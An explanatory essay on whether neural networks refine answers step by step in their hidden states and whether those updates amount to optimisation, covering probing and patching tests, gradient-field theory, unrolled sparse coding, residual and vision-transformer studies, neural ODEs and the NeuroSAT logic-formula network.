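# Do neural networks build their answers step by step? Iterative refinement in hidden states and its relation to continuous optimisation

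## What stepwise construction means and how to test for it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a puzzle, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a long series of simple operations. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the constants in those operations. The lists of numbers between input and output are vectors, and together they form the network's hidden state (some authors say embedding), written h. In most modern networks the hidden state changes many times before any output appears. The hypothesis of iterative refinement is that, in some networks, early operations leave a rough draft of the answer in the hidden state and later ones gradually correct it. A further hypothesis likens these corrections to continuous optimisation, the branch of mathematics that studies how to find the best point in a space by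 moving through it, usually in small steps. Its best-known method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves a point a short distance in the direction that lowers a chosen quantity fastest.

The two hypotheses need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. A network could improve a draft by a rule of thumb that doesn't minimise any particular quantity. It could also lower some quantity at every step without anyone being able to read an answer off its hidden state until the last step.

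### Steps and readouts

One step is one update of the hidden state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

Here x is the input, t counts the steps, and F is the function that a layer or block of layers applies to the vectors. In an ordinary network each layer has its own weights, so F is different at every t, and nobody can add a step after training. Other networks apply the same block repeatedly, which is called weight sharing, looping or recurrence in depth. They can run for more steps than they did in training, for example 100 passes instead of 16. Asking whether the hidden state reaches a fixed point, and whether that point is an attractor, makes full sense only for these networks. A fixed point is a state that a further step leaves unchanged, and it is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. If the state of an ordinary 24-layer network hardly changes over its last four layers, we can't confirm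 that it has settled, because there is no layer 25.

Identifying an answer in the hidden state also requires a readout, a procedure that turns h(t) into a candidate answer. The network's output layer is the readout for the final state. Researchers have to supply one for earlier states, and much of the disagreement about whether a network refines its answers is actually about readouts.

### Refining, assembling and waiting

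Three pencil-and-paper calculations show different ways to build an answer step by step. Newton's method for the square root of 2, started at 1, gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. Each value is an estimate of the full answer and is more accurate than the one before. Multiplying 3,412 by 7 with the school method gives the digits of 23,884 from right to left. Each digit is final once it is written, and the remaining digits do not exist yet. The third calculation finds whether a thousand coin flips contain an even number of heads by tracking whether the count so far is odd or even. Every update depends on this running tally, but before the final flip the tally is no better than chance at predicting the answer.

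Only the square root is iterative refinement, in which successive steps improve a draft that the hidden state already holds and that later steps use. The multiplication computes different parts in sequence, and the coin flips give no readable answer until the end. In practice, the multiplication is hard to tell apart from refinement, because a score that counts correct digits climbs steadily there too. The difference is that refinement overwrites parts of an earlier answer with better ones, which school multiplication never does.

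### Four tests and what they miss

The obvious first test is to try to read an answer from the hidden states partway through the computation, and the two standard tools for this are linear probes and the logit lens. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the entries of h with a threshold. Researchers train it on many hidden states to detect a given fact, such as whether a certain cell of a puzzle holds a 7. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state as though it were the last.

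The logit lens misses an answer that an early layer stores in a form the output layer cannot decode. A probe can make the opposite error, because training may teach it to work out a fact from information that the network itself never combines. To check for this, researchers train the same probe directly on the input. If it scores 80 per cent there and 83 per cent on the fifth layer, the first five layers have added little. Researchers also train the probe on the hidden states of an untrained network of the same shape. This control is stricter than it may seem, because random layers mix the input in many ways, some of which make a fact easier to pick out.

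A readable answer should also improve from step to step, as measured by a score computed outside the network, such as the number of correct cells, the number of satisfied conditions, or the squared distance from the truth. The score has to improve on single inputs, since an average can improve smoothly while every individual run jumps. Accuracy at the output does not show whether the answer improved gradually. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) trained RoBERTa, a language model with 24 layers, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and applied one shared output layer to the state after every layer. The loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure labels, stayed high until the last few layers, with a spike at the 19th. They then trained a second version under the constraint that each layer must cut the average loss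 by a set fraction. Its loss fell smoothly from layer to layer, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews was within 0.3 percentage points of the first version's. However, ordinary training had fitted the first version's shared output layer only to the last layer's states, so the high loss in earlier layers may reflect an answer in a form that the output layer could not decode.

The network may not use the draft, even if the answer is readable and its score rises. The draft could be a by-product, while the computation that produces the output happens elsewhere in the same vectors. To test this, researchers need to change the hidden state during a run and see whether the output depends on it. In activation patching, they replace the state, or part of it, with the state from a run on another input. If later steps build on the draft, replacing it with the draft from a different puzzle should push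 the final answer towards that puzzle's solution.

A network that is good at refinement may instead correct a bad draft that has been patched in, leaving the output the same as before. An unchanged output could therefore mean either that the draft does not matter or that later steps fixed it, and one has to follow the readout after the patch to tell which. Patching also copies much besides the draft, and combining states from two runs may produce one that never arises naturally. The network's response to such a state is weak evidence of how it normally operates.

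The remaining test, which applies only to networks that reuse a block, is to run the block for more steps and see whether the answers improve, especially on harder inputs. Improvement fits refinement well, but it also fits assembly, since a longer multiplication needs more steps. A lack of improvement proves even less, because the draft may already be finished or the block may work only for the number of passes used in training. The result of this test is best treated as supporting evidence. A case for refinement has to pass all three of the other tests, which correspond to parts of the definition.

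### Three claims about optimisation

Optimisation needs an objective, a single number that scores a candidate answer, such as a squared error or a count of broken rules. Lower scores are better here, and scores where higher is better can be converted by flipping the sign. The claim that a network "performs optimisation" in its hidden states can mean any of the following.

1. The descent claim: the steps lower some objective.
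2. The gradient claim: the steps point along the negative gradient of a named objective, the direction in which it falls fastest.
3. The algorithm claim: the steps match a named algorithm one for one, in length as well as direction.

These claims need different evidence. Gradient descent and Newton's method can start at the same point, lower the same objective and stop at the same minimum, so only the intermediate states can show which method a network resembles. For the gradient claim, the natural measurement is the cosine of the angle between a step and the negative gradient, as used in studies of whether the layers of image classifiers align with the loss gradient. Small cosines are easy to misread in high dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, so a consistent value of 0.1 is very unlikely to be due to chance.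 But a step with a cosine of 0.1 still has 99 per cent of its squared length in directions perpendicular to the gradient.

It also matters whether the network could compute the objective. A training loss compares the output with the correct label, which the network doesn't have after training, so no layer can calculate the gradient of that loss. If a classifier's layers still move the state downhill on it, as they did in the constrained RoBERTa, that is because training shaped them to do so on typical inputs. Other objectives depend only on the input and the draft answer, such as how many conditions of a logic formula a candidate solution breaks, or how badly a candidate rule fits the worked examples in a prompt. A network could in principle use these objectives to evaluate its own draft and correct it on an input unlike any in training, which is the main reason the optimisation hypothesis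 is interesting.

### When a step is a gradient step

With the input held fixed, a step can be written as h(t+1) = h(t) + V(h(t)). The update field V gives the change that a step makes to each possible hidden state. Given only V, we can ask whether it is the negative gradient of some objective E.

A smooth field V on the whole space is the gradient of some function exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of V changes with the j-th component of the state. If V = −∇E, this entry is minus the second derivative of E with respect to components i and j. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the entry in row j and column i is the same. *Gradient Networks* (2024) uses this symmetry condition to design networks that are gradients by construction. The condition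 can also be tested on the Jacobian of the whole step, which differs from the Jacobian of V only by the identity matrix, which is symmetric.

A small example shows how a process can look like descent and fail the condition. Take a hidden state of two numbers and the step

h' = h − 0.1Ah, where A has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

From h = (1, 0), Ah = (1, −1), so the state moves to (0.9, 0.1). Its distance from zero drops from 1 to √0.82, about 0.906. Every later step shrinks the distance by the same factor and turns the state by about six degrees, so it spirals into the origin. The descent claim is true here, with distance from zero as the objective. But A's off-diagonal entries are 1 and −1, so it is not symmetric, and the field is not the gradient of any objective. To see why, suppose the arrows pointed downhill on some landscape. At every point on the circle of radius 1, the arrow has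 a component along the circle in the direction of the spiral. Someone walking once around in that direction would therefore go down the whole way and still return to the starting height, which is impossible. The steepest way to reduce the distance is straight at the origin, and each step is 45 degrees off that direction.

Such fields occur in working systems. In *Drifting Fields are not Conservative*, Franz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) studied a method for training image generators that pushes generated samples towards real data along a hand-designed field. They found that most versions of the field have a Jacobian that is not symmetric, so the field is not the gradient of any loss function, yet the method produces high-quality samples. They also built a corrected field that is a gradient, and it performed about equally well. This example concerns training rather than the inner steps of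 a network, but it is a reason not to infer an objective from good results.

A symmetric Jacobian has consequences over time only if the field stays the same. *Differential equations as models of deep neural networks* (2019), which treats layers as moments in a continuous flow, shows that with a symmetric Jacobian and constant weights there is an energy that never rises along the flow, as in the networks John Hopfield proposed as models of memory. If every layer has its own weights, each may have its own energy, and layer 7 need not lower the energy of layer 6.

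### Why the descent claim is cheap

The symmetry condition assumes Euclidean distance between hidden states. "Steepest" means the largest drop per unit of distance, so a different measure of distance, or metric, gives a different steepest direction. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the cost (x − 1)². Gradient descent on x and gradient descent on the square root of x both end at x = 1, but at different rates. If both start from x = 2, then when the first reaches 1.37, the second is already at 1.01. Neither is the single correct gradient descent for that cost. The coordinates of a hidden state are just as arbitrary, because one can, on paper, stretch or shear all the vectors and adjust F to compensate without changing the network's outputs.

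If the metric can be chosen freely, almost anything counts as gradient descent. A strict Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls whenever the system is in motion. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function*, proved that any continuous-time system with such a function is gradient descent on that function under some metric, at all points where the system is not at rest. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, gives a short construction. At each point, the metric is chosen so that the direction of motion is perpendicular to every direction in which the function stays level, and the length of the velocity is set to give the correct rate of fall. For the spiral above, at the point (1, 0), with half the squared distance as the function, the metric's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1,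 1). Multiplying the ordinary gradient (1, 0) by the inverse of that matrix gives (1, −1), which equals Ah.

A preconditioned gradient step multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step, which is often sensible. But if the matrix can be chosen afterwards, separately for every point, any step less than 90 degrees from the negative gradient qualifies. Surace and colleagues point out that a metric on n dimensions consists of n(n+1)/2 functions, which is 500,500 for a hidden state of 1,000 numbers. They also note that a system that settles stably always has a smooth Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system settles. Together, these results mean that "the steps descend some objective" is hardly a stronger claim than "the state settles down". The gradient claim is worth making only if researchers name both the objective and the metric, or the preconditioner, before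 looking at the steps.

However, Bárta proves that no metric makes the dynamics a gradient flow in a neighbourhood that includes the fixed point if the Jacobian there is invertible and has complex eigenvalues, which indicate rotation. The proof covers Lyapunov functions that are twice differentiable. The spiral is such a case, with eigenvalues 1 + i and 1 − i. Its constructed metric has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) along one axis and (1, −1) and (−1, 2) along the other, however close to the origin, so it has no limit there. A hidden state that spirals into a fixed point under these conditions is therefore not following a gradient there, even a preconditioned one. It might still be optimising, since methods with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step, also produce spirals.

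### Networks built to optimise

Some networks take their equations from an optimiser, and they give an idea of what the claims look like when there is reason to expect them to hold. The oldest line of work concerns sparse coding, the problem of rebuilding an input x from as few columns as possible of a fixed matrix W. The objective is

E(h, x) = ½‖x − Wh‖² + α‖h‖₁

where the last term is α times the sum of the absolute values in h and favours zeros. It depends on the input and the draft alone. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, minimises it by repeating

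h(t+1) = shrink(h(t) − (1/L)Wᵀ(Wh(t) − x))

The part in brackets is a gradient step on the squared error, with a step length of 1/L, small enough to prevent overshooting. The shrink function then moves every entry towards zero by α/L, stopping at zero if the entry would otherwise cross it.

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, observed that one round of ISTA has the form of a network layer, because it adds a matrix times the old state to a matrix times the input and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Their learned ISTA keeps this form, fixes the number of rounds and trains the matrices to get as close as possible to the optimal code in that many rounds. A second network, based on a faster algorithm, needed a tenth of the original algorithm's computation to reach the same error. The networks are faster because they specialise in the kind of input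 found in the training data, and Gregor and LeCun warn that nothing guarantees convergence to the true optimum if the networks run for more rounds than they did in training.

Whether a network derived from an optimisation algorithm minimises the original objective depends more on its training loss than on the algorithm it came from. Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, kept ISTA's matrices and trained only its step sizes. When they trained against the true signals, the network recovered signals more accurately than ISTA but no longer minimised ISTA's objective. When they used the objective itself as the training loss, the network reached nearly the same solution as ISTA, but faster. Every step in the first network still took its direction from the gradient of the squared error, by construction, so the gradient claim can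 hold even when the network does not minimise the objective. Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, proved that for a large class of such networks, if the network converges to the minimum of this objective, its last layers must be ISTA with learned step sizes. This is an unusual case in which a network's behaviour is enough to establish the algorithm claim, at least for those layers.

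Researchers have also derived the layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as descent steps on various energy functions. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues point out that after ordinary training, the steps do not steadily lower the energy. The training loss is a different objective from the energy, and nothing makes the learned weights satisfy the conditions under which the derivation holds.

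Iterative amortized inference learns the update rule itself. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) applies this to models that compress an image into a short description and rebuild the image from it. The objective rewards faithful reconstruction and penalises improbable descriptions, so it needs no label. A trained network takes the current description and the gradient of the objective, outputs a new description, and repeats. On images of handwritten digits, it converged faster than conventional optimisers and reached better values on average. It was trained with only 16 steps but remained stable over hundreds. This is strong evidence for the descent claim on a named objective. It does not establish the gradient claim, because the learned rule can transform the gradient in any way, and a variant that used raw errors and no gradients did better when steps were few.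 Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Iterative Amortized Inference*, place learned optimisers and language models that learn from examples in a prompt under one framework. They caution that demonstrations of gradient descent inside such language models come from specific set-ups and that it is unclear how far they generalise.

Deep equilibrium models, which Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2019, have no fixed number of steps. A numerical solver looks for a state h that satisfies h = F(h, x), and the model passes that fixed point to the output layer. The intermediate states depend as much on the solver as on the network, so a readable draft among them would be weak evidence about F. The fixed point also need not be the minimum of an objective function. For example, the two-number spiral has a fixed point at the origin, and a deep equilibrium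 model could use the spiral as its F.

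## Image classifiers with residual connections

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or truck. In older classifiers such as VGG, every layer replaces the hidden state with a new one. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the residual network, or ResNet, a chain of blocks that each compute a change and add it to the state they receive:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(h(i))

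F is a network of two or three layers, and each block has its own weights. The state is a grid of vectors, one for each image position. Most ResNets have three or four stages. All states within a stage have the same size. From one stage to the next, the grid shrinks and the vectors get longer.

The residual formula h + F(h) is not by itself evidence of refinement, because any step G fits it if F(h) = G(h) − h. The addition suggests refinement because each block passes on its input plus a change that can be read as a correction.

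### One estimate or many paths

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that the blocks within one stage of a network all estimate the same features, roughly at first and then more precisely. On this view, features become more abstract only between stages, whereas the usual account was that they do so at every layer, from edges to shapes to objects. If so, the difference between a feature's value after any block and its final value in that stage should average zero over many images. They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the first three of the four stages, the differences averaged close to zero and their spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

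The shrinking spread is weaker evidence of refinement than it looks. The error after a given block is the sum of the changes that the remaining blocks make, with the sign flipped, so a series of random changes averaging zero would also give a mean error of zero and a spread that shrinks as fewer changes remain. Greff and colleagues also reproduce pictures of a single feature over three blocks. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated it most showed three light sources and six shiny reflections, and in later blocks eight of the nine showed reflections. This looks like refinement of a feature rather than of the network's answer.

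Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, offered a rival account. Writing out two blocks gives

h(2) = h(0) + F₁(h(0)) + F₂(h(0) + F₁(h(0)))

Data can go through each block or around it, so n blocks create 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Veit and colleagues argued that these paths behave much like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose outputs are averaged. They trained a ResNet with 110 layers, or 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. Deleting any single block afterwards had no noticeable effect on accuracy, except at the blocks where the grid shrinks, where accuracy fell modestly. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. As they deleted or swapped more blocks of the ResNet, its error rose smoothly, reaching about 20 per cent with ten blocks deleted.

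Both views explain these results. On the ensemble view, deleting a block leaves half the paths intact. On the refinement view, the next block receives a slightly worse version of the same features and can still improve it. Shuffling blocks is also harmless on either view, at least when their states have the same size, and Veit and colleagues swapped only such blocks.

They also found that paths through 5 to 17 blocks carry almost all of the gradient during training, though they make up only 0.45 per cent of all paths. When they trained a network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch, its error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for one trained with all 54. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches per block that had an error of 6.42 per cent. This was slightly better than the original 110-layer ResNet with as many weights (6.61)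 and slightly worse than an improved version of that ResNet (6.37). A long chain of corrections is evidently not necessary for this accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a deep network may still use one. The paths are also not separate networks, because F₂ is nonlinear and acts on the sum of its inputs.

Testing whether later blocks compensate for damage to earlier ones could distinguish between the accounts, because the members of an ensemble would not do this. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of networks that make predictions from tables of data, treats such self-repair in transformers as support for iterative inference.

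### Why training favours downhill steps

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tied refinement to a named objective, the classification loss. Let L(h) be the loss that results from attaching the final classifier directly to a state h. If F is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h)

The last term is the dot product of the block's output with the gradient. Applying the expansion to the last block, then to the one before it, and so on back to block i gives

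L(h(n)) ≈ L(h(i)) + Σ F(h(j)) · ∇L(h(j)), summed over blocks j = i to n − 1

Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making the dot products negative, so that each block moves the state in a direction less than 90 degrees from the downhill direction. Training therefore favours blocks that descend the loss, although the training procedure doesn't explicitly require each block to do so.

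The argument holds only if the steps are small. If the cosine between F and the gradient is −c, the first-order drop in the loss is c‖F‖‖∇L‖, while the neglected terms can raise the loss by roughly ½λ‖F‖², where λ is the largest curvature of the loss nearby. The loss is sure to fall only if ‖F‖ is below about 2c‖∇L‖/λ, so a step almost perpendicular to the gradient has to be very short. The sum also makes sense only where the classifier can take the state as input, which in a ResNet with several stages means the last stage.

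### The measurements on CIFAR-10

Jastrzębski and colleagues compared four architectures. The original ResNet-110 has three stages of 18 blocks, and a wide ResNet has three stages of four blocks, with vectors up to ten times as long. Both have extra convolutions (layers that apply the same weights at every image position) between stages. The other two networks lack these extra layers. A single-representation network keeps its state the same size through ten blocks. An average-pooling network has three groups of ten blocks and shrinks the grid between groups by averaging neighbouring positions.

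The cosine between a block's output and the loss gradient was negative on average for every block of all four networks, on both training and validation images. It was more negative in later blocks, but only about −0.1 even at the last block of ResNet-110. That is well beyond chance for a state with 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but almost all of the update is still perpendicular to the gradient. This supports the descent claim on average over images, but counts against the claim that the blocks take plain gradient steps.

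In the two networks without extra convolutions, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, as measured by ‖F(h)‖/‖h‖, and later blocks changed it little. Removing one of the early blocks, especially the first, ruined accuracy, whereas removing most of the later ones had a minimal effect. Both differences between early and late blocks were smaller in ResNet-110 and the wide network, where the extra convolutions could do some of the early blocks' work. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mostly build a new representation and late blocks mostly refine it. Consistent with this, accuracy rose very gradually when they attached the classifier after each block of the last stage.

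They also asked which images a late block affects. They called an image borderline if a change of less than 10 per cent in probability would make a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one correct. Over the last five blocks of ResNet-110, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the next block often corrected borderline images. These corrections came with a higher loss on images the network already classified correctly, and the loss on test images rose after the last block.

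Predictions can improve gradually across blocks even if later blocks don't use the earlier provisional answer. Li (2024) found in *Residual Alignment* that, in trained ResNet classifiers, the successive states for one image are equally spaced along a straight line, and the main directions of the blocks' Jacobians align across depth. Equal steps along a line would gradually raise the correct class's score, and the relative update size ‖F(h)‖/‖h‖ would fall as h grew longer. But the blocks could just as well be adding similar contributions as correcting errors, and equal steps are not evidence that the state is converging.

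### A gradient that needs the label

Successful training nearly guarantees a negative average cosine. When the steps are small, the dot products in the sum above add up to roughly L(h(n)) − L(h(i)), which is negative if the loss is lower at the end than at block i. The spread of the descent over many blocks is more informative, because successful training doesn't require it. In the ordinarily trained RoBERTa that Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues studied, the loss stayed high until the last few layers.

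The blocks also cannot be computing this gradient, because the network has no label after training. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network used p in place of the missing y, the result would be zero. More generally, if the classifier's prediction were already the best possible from h(j), no function of h(j) could lower the loss on average. Late blocks can lower the loss on new images only because the state holds information that the classifier cannot yet use, such as signs of wheels that don't yet count towards "truck". During training, the blocks learned to put this information into a form the classifier can use.

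A cruder rule, simply boosting the leading class, would also produce some alignment. ResNet-110 classifies about 94 per cent of test images correctly, so a block that followed this rule would lower the loss on most of them without using any label. Jastrzębski and colleagues did find that predictions became more confident over the last blocks, on both borderline and correctly classified images. However, boosting the leading class cannot correct a borderline mistake, so the blocks must do more than that.

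A block can still learn to predict the gradient from the state. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) describes training each new residual block to approximate the negative gradient on training data, where labels are available, so that the block can then work on new inputs without them. A 2020 study introduced this method for conventional networks, along with another that chooses each block to minimise the loss directly, and mentioned in passing that the gradient version performed worse. There is therefore no particular reason to expect training for a low loss to produce exact gradient steps.

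No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the cosine test on newer classifiers. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) applies the same first-order reasoning to choosing where to insert a new block. To first order, a block that starts with zero output can lower the average loss only if it can produce a change that is not perpendicular to the gradient. This condition concerns what a new block could learn and does not show how closely trained blocks follow the gradient.

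### Sharing blocks and adding steps

If late blocks all refine the state in similar ways, one block should be able to replace several. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 in which all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared their weights. The hidden states exploded at the start of training, and the network ended up with a higher test error than a 38-layer ResNet with about as many weights. It did better once every repetition had its own batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the entries of the state to a standard mean and spread. Test error on CIFAR-10 was then 6.62 per cent, against 6.99 for the 38-layer network and 6.13 for the unshared ResNet-110, which has three times the weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the shared network was slightly worse than the 38-layer one. Sharing therefore kept less than half of the benefit of extra depth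 on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100, even though the separate normalisation let the repeated steps differ slightly.

They also ran the last block of an ordinary trained ResNet-110 20 more times. The state exploded again until they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose. Accuracy on borderline test images improved from 43 to 53 per cent, but only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, so the gain was about five images. The average cosine on test images stayed negative even as their loss rose. This may be because the cosine ignores step length and counts every image equally, while a few confident mistakes can dominate the loss.

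Sharing weights between blocks has since worked much better in vision transformers, which also use residual connections. These networks cut an image into patches and keep a vector for each, along with a class vector that feeds the classifier. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a network that applies a single block 12 times. It classified 77.9 per cent of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 78.9 per cent for a standard network with 12 different blocks and ten times as many weights. With vectors half as long, the gap was about ten points, and applying the block more times during training did not close it.

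However, when Byra and colleagues read out the wider network's predicted class after every step, accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. The block's attention, which controls how much each patch contributes to the class vector, located the object best around the middle of the run and got worse while accuracy was still improving. One reused block can therefore carry out different stages of a computation, so reuse does not prove that the network refines its answer. The low early accuracy does not disprove refinement either, because the classifier was trained only on the twelfth state.

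In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) took pretrained vision transformers, which have a separate block for each layer, and built copies that reuse a few blocks and reproduce the original's state after every layer. For DINOv2, a network trained without labels, a copy with two distinct blocks kept 96 per cent of the original's accuracy on ImageNet, and one with three kept 98 per cent. Swapping layers within a phase, meaning a group of layers replaced by the same block, did little harm, but swapping them between phases made the model collapse. This sharpens the division between early and late blocks that Jastrzębski and colleagues drew. Jacobs and colleagues also slightly altered the hidden states and found that the later path corrected itself, with the state's direction converging to a region that depends on the class. This self-correction is better evidence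 for refinement than harmless deletions are, because it shows later layers responding to an altered state. It is little evidence of descent on a classification loss, because DINOv2 was not trained on one.

### Depth as time

Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation dh/dt = f(h, t) by repeating

h(t + Δt) = h(t) + Δt · f(h(t), t)

With Δt = 1, this has the same form as the residual update, so many researchers have treated depth as time and a ResNet as an approximation to a continuous flow. A close match would justify using the mathematics of flows on trained networks. Even a perfect match would not show that a network refines or optimises anything, because a differential equation can describe almost any smooth motion, including the spiral that follows no gradient.

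A residual network and a differential equation can behave differently even when their formulas look alike. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) studied networks of N layers in which each update is 1/N times a function f(h, θ), with weights θ that can differ between layers. They proved that the gap between the network and its differential equation need not shrink as N grows, unless neighbouring layers also become more alike. In one of their examples, f is θ² and the weights alternate between 1 and −1. Every layer adds 1/N, so a state that starts at 0 ends at 1. In the continuous version, θ moves steadily back and forth between 1 and −1, so θ² averages 1/3 and the state ends at 1/3 however many layers there are.

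They also tried to recover a network's earlier states by running its updates backwards, which works if the path is close enough to a smooth flow. Training with these recovered states failed for a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet but succeeded for much deeper networks, including some that started with the same weights in every layer.

A true numerical integrator also becomes more accurate when its time step shrinks. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the motion of a pendulum, not on images. A network built like an Euler step predicted the motion well at the time step used in training, but its predictions got worse and diverged when the step was halved. Networks built around more accurate integration methods stayed accurate. The Euler-type network had learned a good discrete rule for one step size without learning the underlying continuous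 motion.

Later theory shows that a flow can emerge even if neighbouring layers are very different. In *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, Chizat (2025) proved that ResNets with updates scaled by 1/depth approach a differential equation as they get deeper, starting from ordinary random weights rather than the specially correlated ones that earlier proofs needed. The average effect of many layers becomes smooth because the randomness of individual layers cancels out. In *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) removed the condition that the blocks be at least about as wide as the hidden vector, and showed that training in the limit is gradient descent on the weights of the differential equation. This describes how the weights change during training, not whether h descends any objective when the network classifies an image. These results also cover a fixed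 number of training steps, so they don't show whether a fully trained ResNet-101 follows a flow.

The outputs can match the flow more closely than the hidden states do. For depth L, block width M and hidden vectors of length D, the error in the hidden states is of order 1/L + √(D/LM). Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, proved that the error in the outputs is at most of order 1/L + 1/√(LM) + D/LM, up to logarithmic factors. With L = 100 and D = M = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the first expression is 0.11 and the second is about 0.02. The outputs depend, to leading order, on only a few directions of the final state, so most of the error in the hidden vectors does not affect them. A network and a differential equation can therefore classify an image in nearly the same way while their hidden states differ noticeably.

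## A network that solves logic formulas: how an assignment forms in its vectors

The loss that late ResNet blocks reduce depends on a label that the network never receives. In a logic puzzle, by contrast, anyone can score a candidate answer by checking it against the puzzle itself. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard problem of this kind. It asks whether one can set the variables of a formula to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Here is a formula with three variables:

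(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket is a clause made up of literals, which are variables or their negations. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and a solution makes every clause true. The first two clauses force x₁ and x₃ to be equal, and the other four force x₂ to differ from both, so the only solutions are (true, false, true) and (false, true, false).

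An assignment gives every variable a value, whether or not it solves the formula. Setting all three variables to true breaks the fourth and sixth clauses, and changing x₂ to false repairs both. The number of broken clauses can therefore serve as the objective. With 40 variables there are about a trillion assignments, so trying them all is impractical. Conventional SAT solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. The networks below can only handle far smaller ones, but they are interesting for how they find solutions.

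### How NeuroSAT works

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, a graph neural network. Such a network keeps a vector for every node of a graph and updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. NeuroSAT's graph has one node for each literal and one for each clause. One type of line joins each literal to the clauses that contain it, and another joins it to its negation. Every node has a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same learned vector, and all clauses with another.

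Each round has two stages. First, a small network turns every literal's vector into a message, and each clause adds up the messages from its literals and updates its own vector. Then messages go the other way, and each literal updates its vector using the sum from its clauses and the current vector of its negation. If we leave out some extra memory that the update networks keep for each node, a round is

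C(t+1) = U(C(t), Mᵀ m(L(t)))

L(t+1) = U′(L(t), flip(L(t)), M m′(C(t+1)))

L holds the vectors of all literals, and C holds those of all clauses. M has a 1 wherever a literal appears in a clause. The functions m and m′ compute the messages, U and U′ are the update networks, and "flip" swaps each literal's vector with that of its negation. The same weights serve every node and every round, so NeuroSAT can run on a formula of any size for any number of rounds. After the last round, another small network converts each literal's vector into a single number, its vote. The output is the average vote, and a high value means "satisfiable".

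Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT with 26 rounds on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. To make each pair of training formulas, they added random clauses until the formula became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. The two versions differ in only one literal out of about a thousand, so the network can't distinguish them by crude statistics such as the number of clauses. The training label for each formula was one bit, satisfiable or not, so training never supplied an assignment. The trained network correctly classified 85 per cent of new formulas with exactly 40 variables (a test set called SR(40)), including 96 per cent of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73 per cent of the satisfiable ones.

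### Two clusters

When the output is "satisfiable", the literal vectors nearly always end up in two clusters, which match the truth values in a solution. Selsam and colleagues located the clusters with two-means clustering, which places two centres so that the vectors lie as close as possible to their nearer centre. For each variable x, they assigned x to one centre and ¬x to the other, choosing the pairing with the smaller total squared distance. Clustering doesn't determine which centre stands for "true", so they tried both options. One of the two resulting assignments was a solution for 70 per cent of all satisfiable formulas in SR(40).

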